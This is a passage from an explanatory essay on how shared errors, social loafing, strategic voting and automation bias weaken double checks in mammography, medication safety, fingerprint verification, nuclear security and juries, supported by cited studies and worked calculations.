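The English data that Cooper and colleagues analysed do include a comparison group, because the second reader could see the first reader's opinion for 736,701 women but not for another 382,490. They also include *interval cancers*, which screening failed to find but doctors diagnosed within three years. Adding these to the cancers that screening found gives an estimate of how many the first reader missed and how many of those the second reader caught. The last two rows of the table come from that calculation.

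| | Second reader blind | Second reader not blind |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Women in whom screening found cancer | 0.88% | 0.86% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| First reader's misses that the second reader also missed | 73% | 71% |
| First reader's catches that the second reader missed | 4.2% | 3.2% |

By this count, blind second readers missed 22% of all cancers but 73% of those that the first reader had missed. The 73% overstates human error because some interval cancers had not yet appeared at screening or did not show up on the mammogram, and one reader may have flagged a few that the arbitrators then dismissed. These problems affect both columns, though, and the share is about the same in each. Hiding the first opinion did not visibly help the second reader find cancers that the first had missed, which suggests that most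 of the shared misses came from the cases themselves.

The readers' decisions followed the same pattern. For women attending their first screening, Cooper and colleagues estimate that when the first reader passed the mammogram, the second reader flagged it 2.33% of the time if blind and 2.32% if not. When the first reader flagged it, the second reader agreed 69.8% of the time if blind and 74.7% if not. Second readers seem to have copied some of their colleagues' flags but not their all-clears. One plausible reason is that a flag is unusual enough to make a colleague reconsider. An all-clear carries little information because readers pass about 95% of mammograms.

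When the second reader copies the first reader's flag, the case usually skips arbitration, where someone might have spotted a false alarm. This would explain why services recalled slightly more women when the second reader could see the first reader's opinion.

Blinding may not fully explain the lower recall rate. First readers also flagged fewer women when the second reader was going to be blind (5.09% compared with 5.35%), even though first readers had no earlier opinion to copy. Most centres used either blind or non-blind reading for nearly all their mammograms, so the centres that chose blinding may have had better readers or different patients. Blind reading was also associated with fewer recalls in the six centres that used both methods, but women were not randomly assigned to a method.

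A Dutch programme alternated between blind and non-blind reading every month, so differences between centres are less likely to explain the results. *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred at non-blinded or blinded double reading* (Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues, 2015) covers 44,491 blind and 42,996 non-blind screens from the programme. According to Cooper and colleagues' summary, the programme caught 83.1% of cancers with blind reading and 75.5% without it. It found 7.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the blind months and 6.5 in the others, although that difference alone could be due to chance. There were 1.5 interval cancers per 1,000 with blind reading and 2.1 without it.

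Blind reading raised the Dutch recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3%, but in England it was associated with a lower rate. The rules for handling disagreements may explain the difference. The Dutch programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, so copying a colleague's flag didn't change the outcome, but copying an all-clear could prevent a recall. When a third reader later ruled on the Dutch disagreements, blind reading led to slightly fewer recalls than non-blind reading (2.2% versus 2.3%), as in England.

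The two countries' results still conflict on misses. In the Dutch data, second readers who could see an all-clear seem to have deferred to it, but the English data show no sign of this. The Dutch comparison was better designed, but it rests on about 600 cancers found by screening, compared with more than 9,600 in England. Blind reading looks safer either way, because neither programme found fewer cancers with it, but it is unclear how many shared misses it prevents.

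Even a blind second reader finds only a modest number of additional cancers. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018), the first readers of 99,013 mammograms found 616 cancers. The second readers flagged another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. They raised about 6.5 false alarms for each additional cancer they found, compared with fewer than four per cancer for the first readers. If this programme caught 83% of all cancers, as the Dutch one did during its months of blind reading, the second readers found a little over a third of the cancers that the first readers had missed.

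### Whose opinion the second reader follows

Second readers give some first opinions more weight than others. In the Scottish service that de Vries and colleagues studied, second readers agreed more often with colleagues who had more experience than they did and less often with those who had less. Four of the eleven readers also had significantly different levels of agreement with the same partners depending on whether they read first or second. The difficulty of the mammograms alone would not explain that difference, because a mammogram is equally hard whoever reads it first.

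De Vries and colleagues found no link between how often two readers agreed and how many cancers they detected. However, they had too few interval cancers to analyse each pair of readers separately, so the data would not have shown whether junior readers were deferring to senior colleagues' misses.

Sossavi and colleagues tested how readers respond to an AI's opinion compared with a colleague's. They randomly chose whether each case came with marks from the AI or from a radiologist, and whether the second reader knew which. Second readers overturned wrong AI opinions more readily than wrong human ones. When the first opinions were equally correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the opinion came from the AI, mostly because second readers rejected its false alarms.

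Telling second readers where the marks came from raised their correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. These percentages can't be shares of the first readers' errors, because the second readers corrected 213 of 446 such errors, or 48%. The two rates match 60 and 84 corrections in 440 readings each, so they probably describe the AI's cases, with the lower rate for readings where the source was hidden and the higher rate for those where it was revealed.

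Because of this scepticism, the second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a radiologist had marked. They knew the marks came from an AI in only seven of the 13 cases, so that knowledge can't be the only reason. The many false boxes on the same images may have made the correct ones less convincing.

The second readers had good reason to be wary of the AI, which alone correctly passed only 71.5% of healthy cases, compared with an average of 84.5% for the human first readers. (The paper's abstract gives the AI's specificity as 79.5%, but according to the results section, that figure is for the final decision, after a radiologist had checked the AI's marks.) Although the second readers corrected the AI more vigorously, final accuracy was still lower with the AI reading first (80.8%) than with a radiologist reading first (85.0%).

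The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. Cancer was far more common in the study than in ordinary screening, and the second readers did not have the women's earlier mammograms. They had also read a summary of the AI's performance and common mistakes, which a busy screening service might not provide.

### Medication double checks

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before one of them gives the dose. In an *independent* check, the second nurse reads the order, works out the dose and only then compares the result with what the first nurse prepared. In a *primed* check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by reading out the drug and dose and asking for confirmation. A primed check can still catch some mistakes, but the second nurse knows the first nurse's answer before starting.

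The largest trial in the review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) covered 129,234 doses on three Australian wards for older patients (Kruse and colleagues, 1992). The recorded error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. Taken at face value, these rates mean the second nurse stopped 29% of the errors that would otherwise have reached a patient.

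There are good reasons to doubt those figures. Error rates fell on all three wards during the trial, perhaps because the staff knew that researchers were watching. The trial also counted some kinds of error only if somebody chose to report them. Koyama and colleagues cite studies that found errors in 20% to 25% of doses, around 70 to 80 times the trial's rates with one nurse. Definitions of an error vary, but the trial almost certainly missed most errors.

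A later trial of 5,238 insulin injections had a more basic flaw in how it counted errors. Nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched medical records for errors by nurses who worked alone. This could favour double-checking if nurses left out mistakes that a records search would have found. Even with that possible bias, the apparent benefit was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for the same nurse giving many doses.

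A simulation gives a more direct answer, because the researchers planted the errors themselves. They randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to give a drug that required a double check or one that did not. In the double-check group, 33% of pairs caught a wrong dose and all of them caught a wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% in the single-check group. Independent checks caught both errors more often than primed ones. The trial was small, however, and the groups handled different drugs. Nurses may take more care with insulin, the double-checked drug, whatever the hospital's policy.

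Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces medication errors or harm. Only three of the thirteen studies they reviewed were of good quality, and none measured harm to patients. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices agreed that good studies were scarce but still defended selective use of independent checks. The two positions are compatible, since a shortage of good evidence doesn't show that checks are useless.

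The most informative field study found that hospitals rarely get the independent checks they ask for. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues had observers follow 298 nurses through 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. A separate reviewer, who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose, then looked for errors by comparing the observers' notes with the patients' records.

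Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did independent checks on 36 of them (1.0%) and primed checks on 3,296 (92.5%), and they skipped or did not finish the checks on the rest. Double-checking had no statistically significant association with errors on these doses. The odds ratio was 0.89, where 1 would mean no difference, but its confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.21, so the results are compatible with a useful benefit or a small harm. The study also provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because there were only 36.

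For the other 1,577 doses, a second check was optional. Nurses did one about a quarter of the time, and the odds of an error were 29% lower on those doses. Nurses may ask for a check because they have noticed something worth checking, and a colleague may pay more attention to such a request than to a routine one. But because the nurses chose which doses to check, the difference may reflect the circumstances in which they asked. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* that nurses in Westbrook and colleagues' study were more likely to do optional checks when they weren't multitasking, and not multitasking might itself reduce errors.

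Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Combining this with the difference in the 1992 trial gives about 124 hours of checking for each recorded error prevented. The two studies involved different patients and many errors in the trial went unrecorded, so the true figure could be much lower. It would still be high enough for a hospital to ask whether it should double-check every drug on its list.

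Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip or weaken these checks. The reasons include interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Junior nurses may also hesitate to challenge senior ones. In one British children's hospital, nurses complied with the policy at least 90% of the time on 11 of the 15 steps, but independently checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. Working separately should be most useful for calculations, because a nurse who follows a colleague's arithmetic can easily miss a mistake in it.

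Nurses are aware of some of these problems. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, surveyed 274 nurses in three Swiss hospitals. They found that 86% agreed that redundant checks can catch an individual's errors, but 45% agreed that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a double check, and 58% agreed that misleading information or the way orders are filled in often complicates the check. Checking independently doesn't fully solve that last problem, because an ambiguous order can mislead two nurses who read it separately. Some nurses also reported relying too much on the second person, and people can reduce their effort in this way even when neither sees the other's answer.

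### Fingerprint verification

Fingerprint examiners compare a mark from a crime scene with the print of a known person and decide whether the same finger made both. Laboratories commonly have a second examiner verify a match. Here, matching prints from two different people is a false alarm, and failing to match two prints from the same finger is a miss.

The FBI-sponsored study *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) tested 169 examiners. Each worked separately and compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. The examiners made six false matches, a rate of 0.1%, but wrongly ruled out 7.5% of the true matches. No two examiners made the same false match, so a second participant examining the same prints separately would have caught all six. This second check would also have caught most of the wrong exclusions.

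Six false matches are too few to show that such errors are independent. About 23 examiners judged each pair on average, so at most about 130 other judgments could have repeated one of the six errors. None did, but that is compatible with a true repeat rate of up to about 2%. At that rate, a separate second examination would still be very effective, but repeat errors would be many times more common than false matches are overall.

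The case of Brandon Mayfield shows how verification can fail. After bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed more than 190 people in March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. The FBI searched its database and matched the print to Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second FBI examiner and a unit chief confirmed the match. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May, although the Spanish police had already told it that their own comparison was negative, and he spent two weeks in custody. An outside expert appointed by the court agreed with the FBI on the same day that the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man.

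The people who checked the mistaken match knew that an FBI examiner had already made it, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than four independent opinions would have been. The US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General found in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) that the examiners' reasoning was partly circular, because features of Mayfield's known print influenced what they thought they saw in the blurrier one from Madrid.

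The Inspector General also found that the two prints were unusually similar. Searching a database of millions carries this risk, because the computer picks out the strangers' prints that look most like the mark. An examiner who didn't know the first conclusion would have faced the same resemblance and might have made the same mistake. As with the mammograms in Strasbourg, the case was hard and the first opinion was visible, so this one case can't show how much each contributed.

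### Dependence levels in human reliability analysis

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power plants have to estimate the chance that an operator makes an error and a colleague fails to catch it. The standard method comes from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1983). Koyama and colleagues cite the handbook for the claim that any priming between two checks can substantially reduce the chance of catching an error.

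The handbook defines five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that the second person fails if the first has failed. In these formulas, *N* is the second person's error rate on the task when working alone. The table applies the formulas to two people who each make an error 1% of the time.

| Dependence | Formula | Second person fails after the first has failed | Both fail, per 100,000 tasks |
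|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1.0% | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6.0% | 60 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15.1% | 151 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50.5% | 505 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1,000 |

For two equally reliable people, the formulas are the same as the earlier two-layer formula, with the error correlation fixed at 0, 0.05, 0.14, 0.5 and 1. Even low dependence makes a double failure six times as likely as it would be if their errors were independent.

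Swain and Guttmann chose these values by judgment instead of estimating them from data. They intended low, moderate and high dependence to give failure rates of about 5%, 15% and 50% when *N* is small. An analyst picks the level by considering, for example, how close the two actions are in time and place and how the two people work together. Two analysts could reasonably disagree about the level, and choosing high instead of moderate more than triples the estimated number of double failures.

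These criteria can also understate dependence if the analyst overlooks hard cases. By the earlier calculation, blind second readers in England missed 22% of all cancers and 73% of those that the first reader had missed. Zero dependence would predict 22% for the second figure, and high dependence 61%. Cancers that no reader could have seen explain part of the gap. An analyst who looked only at how the two radiologists worked would have no reason to allow for such cancers, and might assume zero dependence because neither reader saw the other's opinion.

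Under these formulas, an organisation can prevent more double failures by reducing the dependence between two people than by training the second one. Suppose each makes an error 1% of the time and they have high dependence. Training the second person until their own error rate falls to 0.1% would reduce double failures only from 505 to about 500 per 100,000 tasks. Reducing the dependence from high to low, with no change in skill, would cut them to 60.

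## Do people review less carefully when they know that others will review too?

In laboratory experiments, they usually do, which is the social loafing mentioned earlier. People monitoring an automated process checked it about a quarter less often when they believed a partner was checking it too.

Loafing lowers each reviewer's accuracy. Unlike the causes of shared error described so far, it can occur even when reviewers don't see each other's answers or find the same cases hard. The dependence penalty doesn't include this loss because it is calculated with individual accuracy held fixed. If an organisation uses its reviewers' accuracy when working alone to predict how well two of them will do together, it will overestimate their combined accuracy, even if their errors are independent.

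### Why a shared check invites loafing

Cymek and her co-authors give a common explanation, taken from the psychologists Karau and Williams, that people work hard on a group task only to the extent that they expect their effort to affect the result. One diligent person can often do the whole check alone, so each of two people may feel that little depends on them.

*Redundancy and Reliability* presents an economic model in which each team member chooses how much effort to put into catching errors. More effort makes a member less likely to miss an error, and harm follows only if everybody misses it. One member's care therefore matters only when all the others have missed the error, which happens less often in a larger team. So in the model, each member of a larger team makes less effort and is more likely to miss an error.

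Suppose that halving your miss rate always takes the same extra effort, and that a reviewer working alone stops at a miss rate of 4%. Two reviewers who care just as much about the outcome, and who split the effort equally, would each stop at 20%. Each would do half as much work as the lone reviewer, and together they would still miss 4% of errors.

Effort may also depend on who the other reviewer is. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, start from the idea that people adjust their effort to how reliable they think the rest of the system is. If so, reviewers could loaf more when their colleague has an excellent reputation than when the colleague has a mediocre one.

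### Two people watching the same process

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 people, nearly all students, work in a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. They had to order chemicals, exchange coolant and monitor an automated system that diagnosed the state of a series of reaction chambers. There were 144 diagnoses to check, and checking one fully required opening two readings.

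The experiment's instructions led some participants to believe they were working alone. The others met a partner, who sat on the other side of a screen, and were told that they shared responsibility for the monitoring and that only the team's result would count. Each person was still individually responsible for the other two tasks.

| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
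| One person who believed a partner was checking too | 85 |
| Both partners together | 125 |
| Two independent people, each checking as much as someone alone | 137 |
| Two independent people, each checking as much as someone with a partner | 119 |

The last two rows estimate how many checks at least one partner would do if partners skipped checks independently. People working alone skipped 22% of the checks, so two people working that way would both skip about 4.9%, leaving 137 done. People working in pairs each skipped more, which lowers the estimate to 119. The real pairs did slightly better than that, so they fell short of 137 because each person made less effort, with no sign that partners tended to skip the same checks.

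Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person, because pairs did not make significantly more checks (125) than people working alone (112). The data don't support a conclusion that strong. Their test result implies that pairs could plausibly make anywhere from 6 fewer checks to 31 more, a range that includes the 25 extra checks that fully independent and diligent partners would have made. The range should probably be wider, because the test seems to have used 36 scores, when 18 people and nine pairs would give only 27 if the two groups were equal in size.

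The drop in individual effort is better established, though its size is also uncertain. The drop grew over time, as people working alone checked slightly more in later stages and people with partners checked slightly less. Pairs were clearly ahead of people working alone only at the start. Participants with partners felt less solely responsible for the monitoring but didn't report being less motivated, so asking reviewers whether they are loafing may not reveal much.

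Some participants may have moved their attention to the tasks that nobody else was doing, which would be a sensible use of time. The paper doesn't report how well they did on those tasks. The automation never failed during the experiment, so the experiment measured skipped checks but not missed faults.

### Expecting individual feedback

Two later experiments, published in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), did include failures. People who shared the monitoring and expected to be evaluated only as a team found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with the partners' results combined, the teams did no better than one person.

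Another group also worked with partners but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. They checked about as carefully as people working alone and found about as many failures, and their teams did better than single workers. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) had found a similar pattern in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*. People with partners checked less than people alone and were more likely to miss unexpected failures, but they loafed less when told that someone would track their individual performance.

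The feedback in the 2018 experiments can't have helped by teaching people to check better, because it was to come only after the work was over. Expecting to be held individually accountable was enough to improve their checking. To get the same effect, a workplace would have to record each person's checks separately, rather than just collect two signatures at the bottom of a form.

These experiments used similar simulated tasks, and people might loaf more or less in ordinary work. A nurse has stronger reasons than a student volunteer to care about a wrong dose. But volunteers know that researchers are watching them, which makes loafing hard to reproduce in a laboratory, as Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* notes. It describes a 2023 experiment in which 44 volunteers inspected electronic components either alone or after a robot had inspected them. According to Susan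 Pinker's *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off*, people loafed beside the robot much as they do beside other people. Cymek, who led the study, said that measuring the problem would require tests with skilled workers in real workplaces.

The field evidence is suggestive at best. Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, report from observations of airline crews that checklists and monitoring work less well than people generally assume. They describe a captain who glances at a familiar panel and answers "Set" to the first officer's challenge. But habit or haste could explain such lapses, and a captain might make them even without a colleague to rely on. The Swiss nurses' reports of relying too much on the second person are more direct evidence, although a survey can't show how many errors resulted.

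### How much loafing cancels a second reviewer

If one person reviewing alone misses 4% of errors, two independent reviewers with equal miss rates will together miss fewer only if each misses less than 20%, because 20% of 20% is 4%. In general, if one person alone misses a share *q*, each of the two must miss less than √*q*.

If reviewing in a pair makes each person find 25% fewer errors, the pair catches more than one person would only when each would catch less than 89% of errors alone. Someone who catches 95% of errors alone would catch about 71% as part of a pair, and two such people would together catch 91.7%. Loafing is therefore most dangerous where people are already very careful, which is also where organisations are likely to insist on a second check.

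### Can more guards mean less security?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could increase the danger. Engineers add backup parts because parts fail separately, but guards know about one another and may leave the work to their colleagues. Sagan called this "social shirking" (reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*).

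Sagan's calculation starts with one guard who is 75% effective and subtracts 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added. Two guards are then 60% effective each. If they fail independently, both fail 16% of the time, so the force is 84% effective. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a proportional loss is more plausible than a fixed subtraction. The table compares Sagan's assumption with two of Bunn's alternatives, in which each added guard reduces every guard's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level.

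| Guards | No shirking | Lose 15 points per added guard | Lose 15% per added guard | Lose 5% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 84.0% | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 83.4% | 90.4% | 96.6% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 55.6% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 99.98% | 0% | 91.2% | 99.5% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 0% | 85.2% | 99.8% |

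Sagan assumes that each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by a fixed amount. Five guards are then worse than one, and six are useless because each guard's effectiveness has reached zero. If each added guard instead lowers effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the force improves up to five guards, then declines slowly and becomes worse than a single guard only at fourteen. With a 5% loss, extra guards keep helping well past ten. The sharp decline in Sagan's result therefore comes almost entirely from subtracting a fixed amount. Bunn points out that many facilities employ large guard forces, so people with experience of running them evidently don't believe that six guards are worth nothing.

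In all three versions, though, shirking makes the second guard worth less than engineers would calculate. The Berlin experiments fit that more modest claim, but they compared only one person with two, so they provide no evidence about the effect of adding a third or a sixth.

The starting figure is doubtful too. Institutional Investor's *Fail-Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe*, which retells the argument, attributes a figure of 75% to research on how often a lone witness to a crime calls the police. A passer-by deciding whether to get involved is a poor model for a guard with an assigned post. Bunn also notes that nobody has published data on how much guards' effectiveness depends on their number, and that it could rise as more guards are added. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade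 them to stay.

Bunn proposed collecting such data during the mock attacks that American facilities already stage. But guards know when a mock attack is happening, so they are unlikely to shirk during one.

Sagan had other reasons for his warning: each new guard might be an infiltrator who could disable the whole force, and people who feel protected may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan simulated all of these mechanisms in *How a System Backfires* and found that extra guards could reduce security because of infiltration, while shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. The simulation assumes that Sagan's mechanisms exist, so it can show only what would follow if they do.

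Sagan's main example of risk-taking is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after both seals in a rocket joint failed in the cold. Four managers at the company that made the rocket had supported delaying the launch, but changed their minds when an official reminded them that the joint had a second seal. Other accounts put more weight on pressure to launch or on NASA's rules for accepting risk, so it is not clear that the managers would have decided differently without the second seal.

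### Strategic voting

A reviewer can also discount their own evidence because they want the right result. Austen-Smith and Banks, in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996), showed that even when everyone in a group wants the same thing, it may not be rational for all of them to vote *sincerely*, meaning for the answer their own evidence favours. A vote matters only when it changes the outcome, and how the others must have voted for that to happen is itself evidence about the right answer.

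In a simple example, three jurors must all vote to convict for the defendant to be found guilty. Each has private evidence that points the right way 80% of the time, the defendant is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the jurors consider both kinds of mistake equally bad. A juror whose evidence suggests innocence can change the verdict only if the other two vote to convict. If those two are following their own evidence, each of their votes multiplies the odds of guilt by 4, while the juror's own evidence divides them by 4. The odds of guilt are then 4 to 1, so the juror should vote to convict despite their own evidence.

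If every juror always voted to convict despite seeing evidence of innocence, a vote to convict would carry no information, and jurors would have reason to follow their own evidence again. In the stable outcome, a juror who sees evidence of innocence votes to convict only some of the time. With three jurors, the rate is 29%. With thirteen, it is 82%, because twelve other votes to convict seem like strong evidence of guilt.

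| | Innocent convicted, 3 jurors | Guilty acquitted, 3 jurors | Innocent convicted, 13 jurors | Guilty acquitted, 13 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority, sincere voting** | 10.4% | 10.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| **Unanimity, sincere voting** | 0.8% | 48.8% | almost 0% | 94.5% |
| **Unanimity, strategic voting** | 7.9% | 37.0% | 14.0% | 37.1% |

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) is famous for showing that when jurors vote strategically, a unanimity rule meant to protect innocent defendants can produce many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. A larger jury may convict more innocent people. The strategic jurors are partly making up for a rule that suits their aims badly, not being careless. With thirteen jurors under unanimity, sincere voting would give the wrong verdict 47% of the time and strategic voting 26%.

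The figures depend on how the jurors weigh the two kinds of error. If thirteen strategic jurors considered convicting an innocent person nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, they would convict only 0.7% of innocent defendants under unanimity, but acquit 66% of guilty ones. Requiring only eight of the thirteen votes to convict would lower both error rates.

People sometimes vote this way in the laboratory. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave groups of three or six people private clues about which of two states was true. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own clue suggested innocence. But the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. For groups that didn't confer, a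 model in which people sometimes choose the worse option by mistake accounted for both findings. Such mistakes can reduce wrongful convictions under unanimity because a single vote for acquittal blocks a conviction.

Real juries also differ from the model because jurors talk before they vote, and in many courts a split jury leads to a mistrial instead of an acquittal. Coughlan (1997), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added each of these features and found general conditions under which sincere voting is stable. Under those conditions, unanimity does better than any other rule. With mistrials, a juror's vote can matter both when everyone else wants to convict and when everyone else wants to acquit, and these two situations pull the juror in opposite directions. But Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity seemed to promote discussion less well than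 some people had thought.

The same reasoning applies to layered review. A reviewer with a mild doubt knows that an objection will matter only if all the others approve, and may conclude that in that case the doubt is probably mistaken. The last checker knows the others have approved, because the document has already passed every earlier layer. If the earlier reviewers also suppressed their doubts, their approvals are weaker evidence than the last checker thinks.

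A reviewer who defers to the others looks the same from the outside as one who loafs, since both let through work that they would have stopped if they had been alone. Telling reviewers to try harder would not help someone who has looked carefully and decided to defer. Scoring each reviewer on their own judgment should help with both problems, because voting against their own evidence would then lower their score whatever the others did.

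## What happens when all the reviewers use the same automated aid?

Reviewers who all use the same automated aid can all repeat its mistakes, even if they work separately and carefully. Suppose software marks suspicious areas on mammograms but leaves a faint cancer unmarked. Three radiologists may each only glance at that part of the image and judge the woman healthy. The software is a common cause of their errors, as the weather was for the jurors described earlier.

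*Automation bias*, or over-reliance on an aid, leads to two kinds of mistake, according to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on a series of experiments. People make an *omission error* when they fail to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. They make a *commission error* when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, a radiologist makes an omission error by overlooking a cancer the aid did not mark, and a commission error by recalling a healthy woman because of a false mark.

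A good aid also makes each reviewer more accurate, so a group may gain more from using it than it loses through shared errors.

### A worked example

Suppose an aid is right on 90% of cases. Reviewers who use it are right 95% of the time when the aid is right and 45% of the time when it is wrong. Their errors are otherwise independent. A single reviewer is then right 90% of the time (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45%).

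We calculate the accuracy of a majority vote by applying the binomial formula separately to the cases where the aid is right and those where it is wrong. The table compares the results with those for unaided reviewers who are each right 80% of the time. The last two columns use the one-factor model from earlier, with latent correlations of 0.25 and 0.5.

| Reviewers | Aided, when the aid is right | Aided, when the aid is wrong | Aided, overall | Unaided, independent | Unaided, latent correlation 0.25 | Unaided, latent correlation 0.5 |
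|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 45.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 42.5% | 93.6% | 89.6% | 86.4% | 83.9% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 40.7% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 89.2% | 85.3% |
| Very large group | 100% | 0% | 90.0% | 100% | 95.4% | 88.3% |

The aided group is most accurate with five members. Its accuracy falls to 93.9% with seven and 93.6% with thirteen, and keeps falling towards 90%, the accuracy of the aid itself, as the group grows. The aid's failures have the same effect as the hard cases discussed earlier.

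Three aided reviewers are more accurate than three independent unaided ones, five are about as accurate as five unaided, and seven are clearly less accurate than seven unaided (93.9% compared with 96.7%). But unaided reviewers are rarely independent. With a latent correlation of 0.25, the unaided group doesn't match the aided one until it has well over a dozen members. With a latent correlation of 0.5, an unaided group of any size is less accurate than one person with the aid. This comparison favors the aided reviewers because it assumes that their only shared errors come from the aid. In practice they would also find some of the same cases hard.

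With the aid, the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.25. Three independent reviewers who were each right 90% of the time would reach 97.2%, so the aided trio, at 93.6%, has a dependence penalty of 3.6 percentage points. The unaided trio is independent and has no penalty, but it is less accurate than the aided trio. An organisation that chose its tools to minimise the dependence penalty could therefore make worse decisions.

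A majority vote corrects a wrong aid only if more than half of the reviewers overrule it, so the most important number in the example is the 45% chance that a reviewer is right when the aid is wrong. If that chance were 55%, most reviewers would overrule the aid in those cases, and accuracy would rise towards 100% as the group grew, instead of falling towards 90%. This assumes that the aid's failures are all equally easy to spot.

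It takes fewer reviewers for a shared aid to lose its advantage in layered review than in majority voting. If the same rates apply to flawed cases, two aided layers miss 3.3% of them, compared with 4.0% for two independent unaided layers. With three layers, the aided reviewers miss 1.7%, compared with 0.8% for independent unaided reviewers.

### A second person beside the same aid

Skitka's experiments used a simple flight simulator. In the first, 80 students tracked a moving target with a joystick, reported when they passed points on a map, and watched four gauges. Some had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the monitor could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

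The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the monitor missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The monitor also gave six wrong instructions, and its users followed 3.92 of them on average. But across all 100 events, students with the monitor responded correctly to 88.7 on average, compared with 83.7 for students without it. The monitor improved overall performance but made its users much worse on the few events where it failed, which is the pattern assumed in the worked example.

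Students who felt that the monitor had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds. This resembles social loafing, with a machine in place of a colleague.

Skitka (2000) reports in *Automation bias and errors* that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events the automated aid didn't announce and to follow its wrong instructions. According to the fuller NASA report, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, in which one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped to monitor and did multiplication problems. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, with no significant difference between crews and individuals.

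Missing 1.85 of six events is a miss rate of 31%. Two independent observers with that rate would both miss only about 10% of events, and an experiment of this size would probably have detected such a large improvement. A smaller improvement, such as a one-third reduction in missed events, could easily have gone undetected. The second student also had arithmetic to do and couldn't press the buttons, so these crews differed from two reviewers who each give a separate verdict.

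Skitka also tested three ways of reducing the errors. Teaching students about omission and commission errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but they missed just as many unannounced events, which came with no prompt to check. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect, nor did adding the word "Verify" to the display.

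### Professionals given wrong suggestions

Experts are also susceptible. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
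|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

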